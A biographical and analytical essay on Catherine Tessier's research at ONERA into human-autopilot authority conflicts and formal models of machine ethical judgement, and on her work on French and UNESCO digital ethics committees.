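# Catherine Tessier: research at ONERA and service on French ethics committees

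## Education and research on autonomous aircraft at ONERA

Catherine Tessier is a research director at ONERA, France's national aerospace research centre, in Toulouse. She works on robotics and artificial intelligence, and has also sat on French committees that advise on the ethics of digital technology, research and defence. Her research connects the two. From the early 2000s to the mid-2010s, she studied what happens when a person and a machine can both take control of the same vehicle, which is close to the ethical question of which of them should have control. A short biography from CCNE, the French national ethics committee for health and the life sciences, lists her research topics as modelling ethical reasoning and the ethics of using "autonomous" robots. The quotation marks are in the original, and they have appeared around the word in her own papers since at least 2006.

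### ONERA and her training

The armed forces ministry supervises ONERA, but the centre does both civil and military research. In a job advertisement, ONERA reported more than 2,100 staff and a 2023 budget of 294 million euros, over half of it from contracts for studies, research and tests. In a press kit, ONERA (2011) described its role as developing basic research into industrial technology, sometimes as far as a working demonstrator.

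Tessier belongs to the Information Processing and Systems department, whose work ranges from software to the human brain. One of its units, in Salon-de-Provence, studies how pilots think so that engineers can design better controls. According to ONERA, five of the unit's 15 permanent staff are neurophysiology specialists. A Toulouse team led by Charles Lesire, who wrote several papers with Tessier in the 2000s, works on safe, embedded and autonomous systems.

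Tessier trained at two aeronautical engineering schools, ENSICA and SUPAERO, and is now a research director, according to the Ministère des Armées' 2025 *Liste des membres du Comité d'éthique de la défense*. An earlier, undated list from the ministry gives her grade as *maître de recherches*, a senior research grade. The author note in Tessier and Dehais (2012), *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, dates her doctorate to 1988 and her *habilitation*, the French qualification for supervising research, to 1999. In 2012 she was also a part-time professor at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute. None of these sources says when she joined ONERA or became a research director, but she was publishing from its Toulouse centre by 1998.

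### What autonomy means for a robot

In robotics, autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out set functions without an operator's intervention, within limits that people have fixed. Tessier and Dehais distinguish it from automation. An automated machine, such as a washing machine, follows a fixed sequence of steps, while an autonomous one assesses its situation and plans on board. By this test, a cruise missile is automatic because people have made all the choices before launch. Tessier and Dehais also treat a machine's autonomy as relative to somebody and to some goal, so describing a drone as autonomous is incomplete without specifying both.

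Lesire and Tessier (2006) wrote in *A Hybrid Model for Situation Monitoring and Conflict Prediction* that "autonomy is not an end in itself in robotic systems". A drone needs autonomy because radio links can fail, a mission may call for radio silence, or the operator may be busy. They graded drones by how much work they leave to the operator. With no autonomy, the operator flies the drone directly from its sensors. With what they called operating autonomy, the drone holds a heading or follows waypoints, and the operator watches for failures. With decisional autonomy, the drone recalculates its own route or replans the mission, and the operator steps in when necessary, provided the link is working.

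### From disagreeing software to stubborn pilots

Tessier's early papers were about agents (programs or people that act towards goals) and what happens when they disagree. The csauthors.net bibliography *Catherine Tessier* begins with a 1996 paper on "constructive difference and disagreement". Tessier, Chaudron and Müller (2000) edited *Conflicting Agents*, a book on how agents manage, resolve or avoid conflict.

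Alongside this, she worked on situation assessment, the problem of turning sensor readings into an account of what is going on. This work began with activity on the ground. In *Dealing with Uncertainty in Situation Assessment*, Castel, Cossart and Tessier (1998) wanted software that could use cameras and radar to track people and vehicles and infer, for example, that a pedestrian was about to get into his car and leave. They represented each such plan as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to exact rules to show how a system's state changes. The software predicts which activities could come next, compares them with the new observation, and opens a new plan for anything it cannot explain.

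The hard part was handling observations that only partly matched the model. Suppose the model expects a vehicle at 15 km/h, and an observer reports an unidentified object at 10 km/h near a building. This could count as half a match, because one condition out of two has a counterpart, or as more than half, because 10 is fairly close to 15. Castel and colleagues doubted that any number would be meaningful. They borrowed the logic of the Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates a moving object's position by predicting it and then correcting the prediction. They replaced the filter's average and spread with a kernel of activities that must appear in each plan and a tolerance of others that may.

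The move to aircraft brought in continuous quantities such as speed and heading. *Particle Petri Nets for Aircraft Procedure Monitoring Under Uncertainty* (Lesire and Tessier, 2005) combined a Petri net with a cloud of particles, or numerical guesses about where the aircraft might be. Their 2006 paper applied this to a simulated drone on approach. The drone descends, turns, and slows down once it reaches the right heading, and the operator has to press an approach button before it slows. At one point, in the likeliest estimate, the drone was still turning and the button had not been pressed. In a slightly less likely estimate, the drone was already slowing without the button having been pressed, which the procedure rules out. Lesire and Tessier took this as early warning of a conflict between operator and drone. Ten time steps later, the operator had pressed the button and the danger had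 passed. In the same decade, Tessier also published on cooperation within satellite constellations. *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots*, a 2005 paper by Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, including Tessier, proposed a prediction assistant for airline crews.

Frédéric Dehais, whose doctoral thesis she directed, brought pilot psychology into the research. In *GHOST* (2003), Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron adopted an existing definition of conflict as "a difference that matters". Crews routinely fly with small inconsistencies, which become conflicts only when they affect something crucial, such as the ability to see the runway. In a preliminary trial with ten pilots, one became convinced that the wrong waypoint was the refuelling area and kept circling back to it until he ran out of fuel, even though the cockpit displayed the correct map.

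Psychologists call this perseveration. Dehais and colleagues reasoned that another alarm would not help a pilot who was already ignoring alarms, so they tried removing information instead. In December 2002 they tested 21 pilots in a flight simulator. Nineteen were heading for Francazal, an airfield where the weather made a safe landing impossible, and the right decision was to go back to Toulouse-Blagnac. Seven flew without help, and none of them turned back. Four crashed, and three landed by luck through a gap in the fog. For the other twelve, an experimenter briefly blanked the display the pilot was staring at and replaced it with a short message. Nine of these pilots turned back. Two of the other three said afterwards that they had been testing the simulator.

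The difference is large, but the blanked display may not explain all of it. An early message, "Don't land", had no effect because the pilots took it for a bug, whereas "Fly back to Blagnac" worked at once. The seven unaided pilots were not told to fly back to Blagnac, so the trial cannot separate the effect of losing the display from the effect of good advice.

### Authority conflicts

By 2012 Tessier had come to think that autonomy was the wrong thing to measure, and she and Dehais preferred to talk about authority, which applies to people and machines alike. They objected that designers who vary a robot's autonomy tend to treat the human operator as "an infallible resort". An agent X has authority over a resource R, with respect to another agent Y, if X can control R to Y's detriment. The weakest form is access, where X may use R; a stronger form is pre-emption, where X may take R from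 Y; and the strongest is a guarantee that Y cannot take it back. Y loses whatever authority X gains. If both can pre-empt, they can keep taking control from each other indefinitely. An authority conflict occurs when operator and machine act on the same resource or goal in incompatible ways.

They produced one at ISAE with a ground robot that searched for targets. When the robot found a target, the operator took manual control to identify it, and at that moment the experimenter triggered a battery fault that made the robot head back to base. Three signs on the screen indicated the change. Eye-tracking showed that nine of the 13 participants saw none of them, and these nine kept trying to steer towards the target while the robot tried to return to base. With 11 other participants, the experimenters replaced the video image for four seconds with the message "Battery failure, robot returning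 to base". Nine handed control back immediately. The other two said they had fully understood the message but thought there was enough charge left to finish, so a clearer screen would not have helped in their case.

### How a conflict shows up in a Petri net

Experiments of this kind can reveal a conflict only after the machine is built. Tessier and Dehais worked with Sergio Pizziol, a researcher at ONERA and ISAE, to look for a way to find conflicts in the design, using Petri nets. A Petri net consists of a set of places P, a set of transitions T, and two functions from P × T to the whole numbers that specify the arrows between them in each direction. A transition can fire only if the places upstream of it hold enough tokens and the event attached to it occurs. Firing removes tokens from the upstream places and adds tokens to the downstream ones.

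Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, designed an autopilot with a protection against excessive speed. If the aircraft is level or descending and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot makes it climb at 1,000 feet a minute. In simplified form, the net works like this:

1. One token marks the autopilot's actual mode. Another marks the mode the pilot has reason to believe in, given the buttons the pilot has pressed and the signals the pilot has noticed. Both tokens start on "level off".
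2. If the pilot orders a climb, a shared transition moves both tokens to "climb", and pilot and autopilot still agree.
3. Suppose that the speed creeps up instead. The protection fires a transition that moves only the autopilot's token to "climb". The pilot's token stays on "level off", because the one sign of the change is a figure on the display that turns red, and the model assumes that the pilot misses it.
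4. The shared transition needs a token on both "level off" places, and one of them is now empty. It can no longer fire. In the jargon, it is dead.

A dead transition in the net marks the conflict. A person can see that "climb" and "level off" disagree, but a computer would need a list of all possible mismatches to find them by meaning, which is hardly feasible. It can instead detect a dead transition from the structure of the net. Earlier formal work needed assumptions about the pilot's imperfect mental picture of the autopilot. This method does not, but it does assume that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic.

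ONERA had already seen the same pattern in an outdoor test. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *What the heck is it doing?*, describe a July 2011 flight of Ressac, a vertical take-off drone, on a three-leg route. It began to rain during the first leg, and the safety pilot took manual control. While bringing the drone in to land, he accidentally flew it over the first waypoint, so the software moved on to leg two. Manual control had suspended the operators' procedure, which therefore stayed on leg one. When the rain stopped and the safety pilot handed back control, Ressac, still following its plan, headed for the second waypoint. The operators, who expected it to resume leg one, "began to panic". About a dozen other team members were also working on the test, and nobody interpreted the drone's behaviour correctly.

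Pizziol and colleagues propose either removing the hidden transition, so that the machine cannot change mode alone, or telling the other party about it. They concede that telling a human is less certain to work, since people miss or misread messages.

### Testing the model on pilots

A net can show that a conflict is possible but not predict how a pilot will respond. For the 2014 paper, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais selected three dangerous mode changes in their autopilot and tested ten pilots on all three in a moving flight simulator. The pilots had between 55 and 12,000 hours of experience and knew the purpose of the experiment. Before the 15-minute test flight, they had an hour's training in which they met each situation and had to recover from it.

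| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met it | Noticed a problem | Solved it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climbed when it should have flown level | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when it should have descended | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The unwanted climb took the aircraft towards other traffic 600 feet above, and most pilots never noticed. They had just taken off and were busy programming air traffic control's instructions into the autopilot. The disconnection came near a target altitude, when everyone was watching the altimeter, but half of the pilots still needed more than 18 seconds to fix it, although this only required pushing one button. When the aircraft levelled off during the descent, nearly all of them noticed a problem, but only one said he understood it. The others thought the autopilot had broken down.

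These failures are striking because the pilots had rehearsed the same situations shortly before, but they are less convincing as a test of the Petri net. Pizziol and colleagues counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some of the pilots who met a conflict failed to solve it, which is an easy standard to meet. They also did not compare the three situations with automatic mode changes that the net had classed as harmless. All the pilots met the situations in the same order, and all were light-aircraft pilots, less used to automation than airline crews. Pizziol and colleagues also say that the method may miss conflicts and that it rates some situations as equal that pilots found very unequal. I think the method is most useful during design, and they might agree, because it gives a designer a list of mode changes to try on real pilots.

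### What the work left open

The papers show in some detail how a sensible pilot and a correctly working autopilot can end up working against each other, but contain much less on which should have control. Tessier and Dehais wanted to give authority to "the most capable agent in the current context", which is a standard of performance. They also wrote that a human being must make some decisions, such as military ones, but offered no argument for this. They listed ways to influence operators without disturbing them, including "subliminal" guidance, as a topic for further research, but did not discuss whether an operator should have a say in that.

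RISC, a CNRS directory, links Tessier to a 2011 meeting on autonomous agents and ethics. In August 2012, Pizziol and colleagues presented the Ressac case at a workshop in Montpellier called "Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents". In their paper, though, an agent's having a right means only that the design allows it to fire a transition.

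## From human-machine conflict to formal models of ethical judgement

Tessier's work turned towards ethics between 2012 and 2016. The first dated sign of this is "Agents Autonomes et Éthique", a one-day workshop she ran with Olivier Boissier, a computer scientist at the École des Mines in Saint-Étienne. RISC files it under 2011, but the CNRS event record and the bulletin of the French artificial intelligence association, AFIA (2013), where Tessier was deputy secretary, both date it to 24 January 2012. Thirteen people met in Lyon to hear six talks. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, proposed logics in which a program can drop a conclusion when it learns something new, so that it can pick the least bad option when moral rules clash. Danièle Bourcier, a CNRS researcher who spoke on law and justice, argued that people cannot settle ethical questions inside machines. Tessier's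 later work has elements of both positions.

That August, she helped to organise the Montpellier workshop at which Pizziol presented the Ressac flight. Florian Gros, a doctoral student in her team, presented a paper there on ethics and authority sharing for armed robots, written with Tessier and Thierry Pichevin, an ethics researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy. The project combined her two subjects, as Gros and Tessier wanted both to keep a robot and its operator within the laws of war in morally difficult situations and to limit authority conflicts between them. They planned experiments on how operators react to a dilemma, varying the "moral rules" given to the robots. The bibliography *Catherine Tessier* omits the 2012 paper, but it lists a 2015 paper proposing a protocol for such experiments and, in 2016, a first formal model of ethical frameworks.

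Tessier has said little about why she changed subject. The closest she has come to an explanation is an introduction she wrote with Boissier to a set of articles in the AFIA bulletin. They argued that public discussion of digital ethics had focused on privacy, while machine autonomy raised a newer problem that few French teams were studying. They asked which ethics a designer should choose, and how to program rules that come from philosophy or common sense, depend on context and may contradict each other.

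ETHICAA, a project funded by the French national research agency from 2014 to 2017, took up these questions. Its partners defined an ethical conflict as one with no "good" resolution, and chose two test cases: a drone under the joint control of a person and a program, and privacy settings on a social network. Tessier co-wrote the project's roadmap, *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015). She and Vincent Bonnemains, also of ONERA, co-wrote its white paper with others.

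### Facts, decisions and events

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, give the fullest account of the ONERA model. Claire Saurel also worked at ONERA. The three researchers wanted a program that could judge the options in a dilemma and explain its judgement. Their example was a rescue robot that has to choose which earthquake victims to help first. They also thought the machine could show its operator arguments for and against each option, including some from ethical frameworks that the operator might not have considered. This use follows from Tessier's research on shared authority.

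They thought a list of moral rules would not be enough, because rules conflict. On a motorway with black ice, for example, one rule may require a driver to keep above 80 km/h and another to keep below 30 km/h. They also did not want the machine to learn ethics by copying people, since it could learn their misconduct too.

Their model has four basic elements. A fact is a variable with two opposed values, such as "five people alive" and "five people dead". A list of facts makes up a state of the world. A decision is a choice to do something or to do nothing. An event is what happens as a result, and its consequence is a new state in which some of the facts may have changed. In plain notation:

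- Event(decision) = event
- Consequence(event, initial state) = new state
- Judgement(decision, initial state) = acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined

Bonnemains and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and somebody on a bridge could stop it by pushing a fat man onto the track. The decision "push" leads to the event "trolley hits the man", and then to a state in which he is dead and the five are alive. The decision "do nothing" leads to a state in which he is alive and the five are dead. The researchers reason about decisions instead of actions because an agent can also choose to let somebody else act.

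The model rests on some large assumptions. The agent knows every option and all its effects, and every human life counts equally.

### How each framework reaches a verdict

The utilitarian framework compares results. It splits each new state into positive and negative facts. If decision 1 leads to state s1 and decision 2 to state s2, then decision 1 is better when both of these hold:

- Positive(s1) is preferred to Positive(s2)
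- Negative(s1) is preferred to Negative(s2), meaning that its harms are the lesser evil

If one decision is better in both comparisons, it is acceptable and the other is unacceptable. Otherwise, both are undetermined. This can easily happen because the preferences form only a partial order, which may not rank, say, a number of lives against the price of a building. The designer can make such cases less common by sorting facts into fields, such as people and goods, and ranking the fields.

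In the deontological framework, whether a decision is acceptable depends on its nature, not its results. People label that nature in advance as bad, neutral or good, and the decision is acceptable if Nature(decision) ≥ neutral. In the trolley case, Bonnemains and colleagues label pushing as bad and doing nothing as neutral, so only doing nothing is acceptable. In the utilitarian framework, only pushing is acceptable, because they prefer five survivors to one.

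Their third framework is the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that also appears in the laws of war. It permits some harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. In the model, a decision is acceptable if it passes three tests:

- **Nature:** Nature(decision) ≥ neutral.
- **Means:** no negative fact brings about a positive fact.
- **Proportion:** Negative(s) is proportional to Positive(s), meaning that the harm is less important than the good, or about as important.

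Pushing the man fails the nature and means tests. Doing nothing fails the proportion test, because five deaths outweigh the one life saved. Both options are therefore unacceptable. This result differs from "undetermined", but it is no more useful to a machine that must choose one of them.

People rank single facts, but the utilitarian and double-effect frameworks compare sets of facts. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two ways to extend the rankings to sets, and the choice between them changes a verdict in their main example. For proportion, EachForOne requires that each harm be proportional to at least one benefit, while OneForEach requires that, for each benefit, at least one harm be proportional to it.

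### The drone dilemma

An automated missile launcher is going to attack an allied ammunition factory of great strategic value. An allied drone's mission is to destroy the launcher, but before it can, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

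Four facts describe the situation: whether the people are safe, whether the drone is intact, whether it has reached its goal and whether the factory is safe. If the drone interposes itself, the only positive fact is that the people are safe, and the other three are negative. If it pursues its goal, harm to people is the only negative fact. Bonnemains and colleagues obtain these verdicts:

| Framework | Interpose itself | Pursue goal |
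| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian, no ranking of people and goods | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect, EachForOne | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect, OneForEach | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The utilitarian verdict depends entirely on ranking people above goods, because the scenario does not specify how many civilians are in danger or what the factory is worth. Under that ranking, any harm to a person outweighs any loss of goods, so a sprained ankle would count for more than the whole factory. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that ignoring magnitude in this way could lead to questionable conclusions.

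The deontological verdict follows directly from the labels given to the decisions. The three authors assume that both decisions are good, so both are acceptable and the drone gets no guidance. If they had labelled abandoning civilians as bad, only the other decision would have been acceptable.

Under double effect, interposing fails the means test because the drone's destruction is what saves the people. This verdict depends on counting the loss of the drone as a negative fact. If it isn't counted, the decision passes all three tests, since neither the missed goal nor the exposed factory helps to save anyone. A designer who considers a drone expendable would therefore get the opposite verdict from one who considers it an asset.

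Pursuing the goal passes the nature and means tests, so its verdict depends on proportion. The paper assumes that harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. EachForOne needs only one benefit large enough to match the harm, so the decision passes because it saves the factory. OneForEach also compares the harm with the drone's survival, so the decision fails. Oddly, it fails because it has an extra benefit. Worse, adding a trivial harm, such as scratched paint, could make it pass, because the scratch would be proportional to every benefit. EachForOne has a different flaw, which is that one large benefit can excuse any number of harms if each alone is proportional to it.

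The assumption about the factory is also hard to reconcile with the utilitarian ranking. The ranking always puts people before goods, whereas the assumption treats harm to people as at most about as important as the safety of a factory. The two don't formally contradict each other, because the model keeps preference and proportion separate, but it would be strange for one person to hold both views about the same missile.

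### Limits and criticism

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the models as their own interpretation of the frameworks, and discuss how a designer's judgement affects the choice of sensors, the selection of relevant facts, the labels and the rankings. They do not explain how to set the rankings. They treat effects as certain, consider only immediate consequences and leave it to somebody else to recognise that a situation is a dilemma. They also leave out virtue ethics, partly because one generous act does not make an agent generous. They conclude that no single framework is enough, but do not yet have a method for combining verdicts that disagree. They suggest voting systems as one possibility.

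The doctrine of double effect loses the most when formalised. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) explains that the doctrine normally requires that the agent not intend the harm. The ONERA model doesn't represent intention and assumes that the agent never wishes for anything bad. Bonnemains and colleagues were also uneasy that their version rules out self-sacrifice, since people might well expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) describes an extended version of the doctrine that covers self-sacrifice.

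Published criticism has mostly been about testing. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers and put this one among four with "configurable ethics", which offer ways to program various theories without choosing between them. They recorded the model as not evaluated. That seems a little harsh, because the paper works through two example scenarios, which they count as informal evaluation elsewhere. But there is still a gap, because the aim was a form of reasoning that a human observer could consider ethical, and the paper reports no test with observers.

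Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, discusses the more general objection that dilemmas cover only a narrow kind of decision and may reflect the biases of the engineers who pick them. Nallur replies that engineers need a benchmark and will go on using dilemmas until somebody proposes a better one. The ONERA paper can be defended differently. It holds that a dilemma has no truly right answer, so it uses dilemmas to expose hidden assumptions rather than to test whether a machine passes, and the drone example works well for that purpose.

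### Can a robot be ethical?

In a March 2026 lecture on ethics and artificial intelligence, Tessier called the phrases "ethical artificial intelligence" and "ethical robot" misleading, because ethics applies to what people do and not to objects, according to Henri Parlier and Françoise Lafont's report of the lecture, *Éthique et intelligence artificielle* (2026). This seems at odds with her years of work on what CNRS News, in *Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier*, describes as modelling "ethical frameworks within an autonomous agent".

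The two positions are fairly consistent. The 2018 paper puts "ethical" in quotation marks when it describes a machine's behaviour. It also rejects the claim, common in the debate on weapons, that a robot could be "more ethical" than a person, because this would require a single scale for all ethical considerations. Both the paper and the lecture draw on the philosopher Paul Ricœur, for whom morality is a set of established rules and ethics is a process of deliberation. By that definition, the program in the drone does not do ethics, because it only applies fixed tests to labels and rankings that people have supplied. The deliberation takes place when those people argue about whether a factory is worth a civilian's injury.

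The vocabulary is less consistent. "Embedded ethics" refers to "imbuing ethics into an autonomous machine" and sets out to focus on machines with explicit ethics and "full moral agents". Tessier's reported remarks in 2026 rule out such agents. She may have become stricter about language, or her co-authors may have preferred the bolder terms.

If ethics means deliberating case by case, a machine that acts on its own verdict also poses a practical difficulty, because people must finish deliberating before takeoff about a situation they have not yet seen. A machine that instead gives its operator arguments leaves the deliberation to a person. The 2018 paper covers both uses, but Tessier's view of ethics comfortably supports only the use of machines to give arguments.

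### Testing behaviour, and fairness

Some recent work assesses what a system does without giving it an explicit ethical model. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, ran a simulated search drone through 215 scenario configurations and scored its behaviour. The drone was good at finding targets but did not reliably refrain from marking them near bystanders, so they concluded that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be. Such a test can reveal a failure that nobody had included in a list of facts, whereas the ONERA model can show exactly which rule a decision breaks. Both approaches require human judgement. The REBAR team, for example, had to choose 135 observable behaviours and decide what counted as success. Researchers also still use the older frameworks to build tests. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws on consequentialism,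 deontology and virtue ethics for the dilemmas it gives to models that process images and text.

The most recent of Tessier's own publications in the *Catherine Tessier* bibliography is "Operational Fairness for Facial Authentication Systems", which she published in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2022 with Mélanie Gornet and the computer scientist Claude Kirchner. Facial authentication is already in everyday use, for example to unlock phones. It checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing a new image with a stored one. The system accepts the person if the similarity between the images meets a threshold set by people. Fairness becomes a problem when, at the same threshold, the system wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts members of some groups more often than others.

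## Digital ethics committees, research integrity and teaching

Claude Kirchner, who wrote the facial authentication article with Tessier and Gornet, has led all four French digital ethics bodies on which Tessier has served. CCNE lists him as a former president of the ethics committee at Inria, the national computer science institute, as president of CERNA, and as director of the CNPEN. He now chairs the CCNEN. Other members also moved from one body to the next, so Tessier's civil posts are closely connected. Since at least 2014, she has worked with a fairly small group of people who wanted a national ethics committee for digital technology like the one France has had for medicine and biology since 1983.

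### CERNA and its robotics report

In 2010, Inria and the CNRS, France's national research centre, each began a study of digital ethics. Both studies concluded that the field should follow the example of the life sciences. The two bodies set up a shared committee, CERNA, rather than one each, within Allistene, an alliance of French research organisations of which ONERA is an associate member. Max Dauchet, who chaired CERNA for its first six years, recounts its origins in *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier. CERNA began work in 2012 and, he admits, had great difficulty producing opinions at first because the subjects were hard to define. It also held about a dozen conference days, which drew a thousand people in all.

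Tessier was one of CERNA's 19 members when the commission published its first report, *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014). CERNA declined to write new ethical rules for robots because uses such as civilian drones were spreading too fast for rules to keep up. It wanted researchers to make ethics part of their ordinary work and advised research bodies to set up their own committees for practical questions about individual projects.

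Seven of the recommendations concern autonomy, including handovers of control, decisions that a robot makes without its operator's knowledge, and influences on the operator's behaviour. These subjects are close to Tessier's research on authority conflicts, but she didn't necessarily write those passages. According to CNRS News, Raja Chatila, another roboticist, led the working group on robotics.

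### A day of ethics for doctoral students

Tessier led a different CERNA group, which designed a doctoral programme on research ethics. CERNA published the proposal in August 2016, three months after a ministerial order required doctoral schools to ensure that every student received training in research ethics and integrity. The University of Toulouse started a course that year, and Inria followed in 2017.

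The Toulouse slides, *Formation Doctorale "Éthique de la recherche et intégrité scientifique"* by Tessier, Viallet and colleagues (2017), distinguish between law, professional codes, morality and ethics. Laws are binding, and breaking them leads to conviction. Professional codes set rules of conduct, and breaking them can end a career. Morality consists of commands, whether they come from society, religion or oneself. Ethics is case-by-case deliberation that leads only to recommendations. Tessier still had this meaning in mind in 2026, when she objected to the phrase "ethical robot".

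The course also covers the frameworks that she was modelling at ONERA. Its version of double effect requires that the harm not be an end, a condition missing from the ONERA program.

In the main exercise, students split into two groups, each with its own dilemma. Each student first writes down arguments for and against alone. The group then pools them in a diagram, agrees on a recommendation as if it were an ethics committee, and presents it to the other group. Under discussion rules that come from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, students may not intimidate others, including by using technical jargon to shut people out, and must consider the views of people who are not in the room.

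Each student also writes down a question about their own thesis. The slides suggest some uncomfortable ones, such as who chose the subject, who is paying for the work, and whether a supervisor is writing the thesis in the student's place. In an article for *ERCIM News*, Tessier explains the precautions that make such questions possible:

- A class has at most 20 students, who may come from any discipline, and no senior colleagues attend.
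- Two trainers, preferably from different fields, run the day.
- Everyone agrees to confidentiality, and students can submit their questions anonymously on sticky notes.
- Phones and computers are banned.

After a little over two years, more than 1,000 doctoral students had taken the course. Tessier reports that the feedback was overwhelmingly positive, although a few students found the dilemma exercise aggressive or irrelevant, and some reacted with hostility to the philosophical and historical references. The feedback is evidence that students valued the day, but finding out whether they later behaved differently as researchers would require following them up and comparing them with students who had not taken the course.

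### COERLE, and a committee she did not join

Tessier sat on COERLE, Inria's operational committee for assessing legal and ethical risks. CERNA had recommended this kind of committee for questions about individual projects. CNRS News lists her as a member while she was also at CERNA. A CCNE biography written after her work for UNESCO still lists her on "Inria's Research Ethics Board", which appears to be the same committee. Neither source gives the dates of her service or describes a case she handled.

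The CNRS has its own ethics committee, COMETS, which publishes opinions but does not approve projects or investigate misconduct. Two of Tessier's colleagues at CERNA, Bourcier and Ganascia, also belonged to COMETS, and Ganascia chaired it from 2016 to 2021. The member lists for 1994 to 2025 in COMETS's *CNRS ethics committee* do not include Tessier.

### The CNPEN and the argument about words

In July 2019, the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked the president of CCNE to set up a pilot committee for digital ethics. The committee, CNPEN, first met on 4 December 2019. Its job was to answer questions from the government, take up subjects on its own initiative, inform public debate and test whether France needed a permanent committee. CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020) lists Tessier among the committee's 27 members.

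The government's first three questions concerned chatbots, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis with AI. The question on vehicles covered the tension between automation and human control, which Tessier had studied in aircraft. Between the start of the pandemic and July 2020, the committee published three bulletins, on subjects from disinformation to remote medical care, and an opinion for two ministers on digital tools for ending the lockdown.

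Tessier's most visible work for the CNPEN is the 2022 book, which she edited with Kirchner and Éric Germain. It contains 14 chapters by individual members and five texts drawn from the committee's work. The members also signed a manifesto calling for a permanent and independent committee. In their introduction, Germain and colleagues summarise Tessier's chapter as a warning that loose vocabulary leads to excessive demands and promises that are often unfounded. Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher and physicist on the committee, had a different starting point. He wanted people to become more at home with digital objects by seeing them as part of a long cultural history.

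### UNESCO's recommendation

While the CNPEN was dealing with the pandemic, Tessier was also helping UNESCO write a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The expert group had 24 members, appointed for 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. It wrote a first version online between late March and early May 2020. Consultations over the summer brought in more than 50,000 comments, and the group had revised the text by early September, according to UNESCO's *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). UNESCO adopted the final version, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 23 November 2021.

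The first draft describes AI systems as having "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks", but in her March 2026 lecture Tessier called it anthropomorphism to say that AI "learns" or "understands". She may have changed her mind after 2020, but she was writing about misleading vocabulary by 2022, so she more likely accepted wording she would not have chosen herself. This is a good reason not to read a committee's text as the opinion of any one member.

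### The CCNEN and the opinion on neurotechnologies

A decree of 23 May 2024 created the permanent committee, the CCNEN. It advises public authorities on the ethics of digital technology, organises public debates and exchanges ideas with similar bodies abroad. It can choose its own subjects but has no power to make rules. Kirchner (2025), in *Libertés de penser et de s'exprimer*, quotes the decree's guarantee that the committee works in complete independence.

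The prime minister appointed the members on 4 September 2025, more than a year after the decree. The research minister had put Tessier's name forward. The appointment notice, *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* in the *Journal officiel* (2025), misspells it as "Teissier". The CCNEN's announcement, *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025), spells it correctly and adds that members are unpaid. Six of the 20 members, including Tessier, had been on the CNPEN's 2020 list.

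The CCNEN's first opinion, *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), is a joint opinion with the CCNE on devices that measure or alter brain activity. It is number 10 because the numbering continues from the CNPEN's nine opinions. Tessier and the neurologist Jean-Antoine Girault were co-rapporteurs, the two members responsible for the working group's opinion, and Anaëlle Martin drafted it. In *Neurotechnologies*, Girault (2025) mentions 20 hearings. The two committees adopted the text in February 2026 and published it on 7 April.

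A brain-machine interface turns brain activity into a response from a machine, for example to help a paralysed person communicate. The committees see real benefits for some patients. Outside medicine, they consider the benefits very uncertain at best and the consequences very poorly understood, and their recommendations follow from that difference:

| Use | What the committees recommend |
| --- | --- |
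| Invasive devices without a medical reason | Ban |
| Any neurotechnology for children, outside medicine and research | Ban |
| Neural data for targeted advertising or recommendation algorithms | Ban |
| Brain-controlled gambling, purchases or other financial decisions | Ban |
| Neural data in hiring, promotion or dismissal | Treat as discrimination |
| Non-invasive brain stimulation | Regulate as a medical device |

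They also want the law to treat all neural data as sensitive personal data, and prefer that devices process it locally. If a device acts automatically on brain signals, they want its error rate checked regularly and an emergency way out in case its response could be dangerous. This last demand would fit in Tessier's papers on authority conflicts, although the opinion is collective.

The ban on invasive devices is easy to defend, because brain surgery is risky and has no proven benefit for healthy people. The financial ban is harder to defend as worded, because it covers any decision with financial consequences for the user. It could stop a paralysed person from shopping online through the interface they use to communicate. The committees may not have intended this, since they list the ban among the non-medical uses.

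In October 2025, Kirchner suggested that neural and digital techniques together might give at least partial access to people's thoughts. The later opinion is more cautious, stating that devices available now or soon will probably not be able to "read thoughts" in the ordinary sense. In a brief comment in the CCNE and CCNEN press release, Tessier calls the protection of neural data a priority because access to brain activity touches on the basis of a person's identity.

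### Research integrity at ONERA

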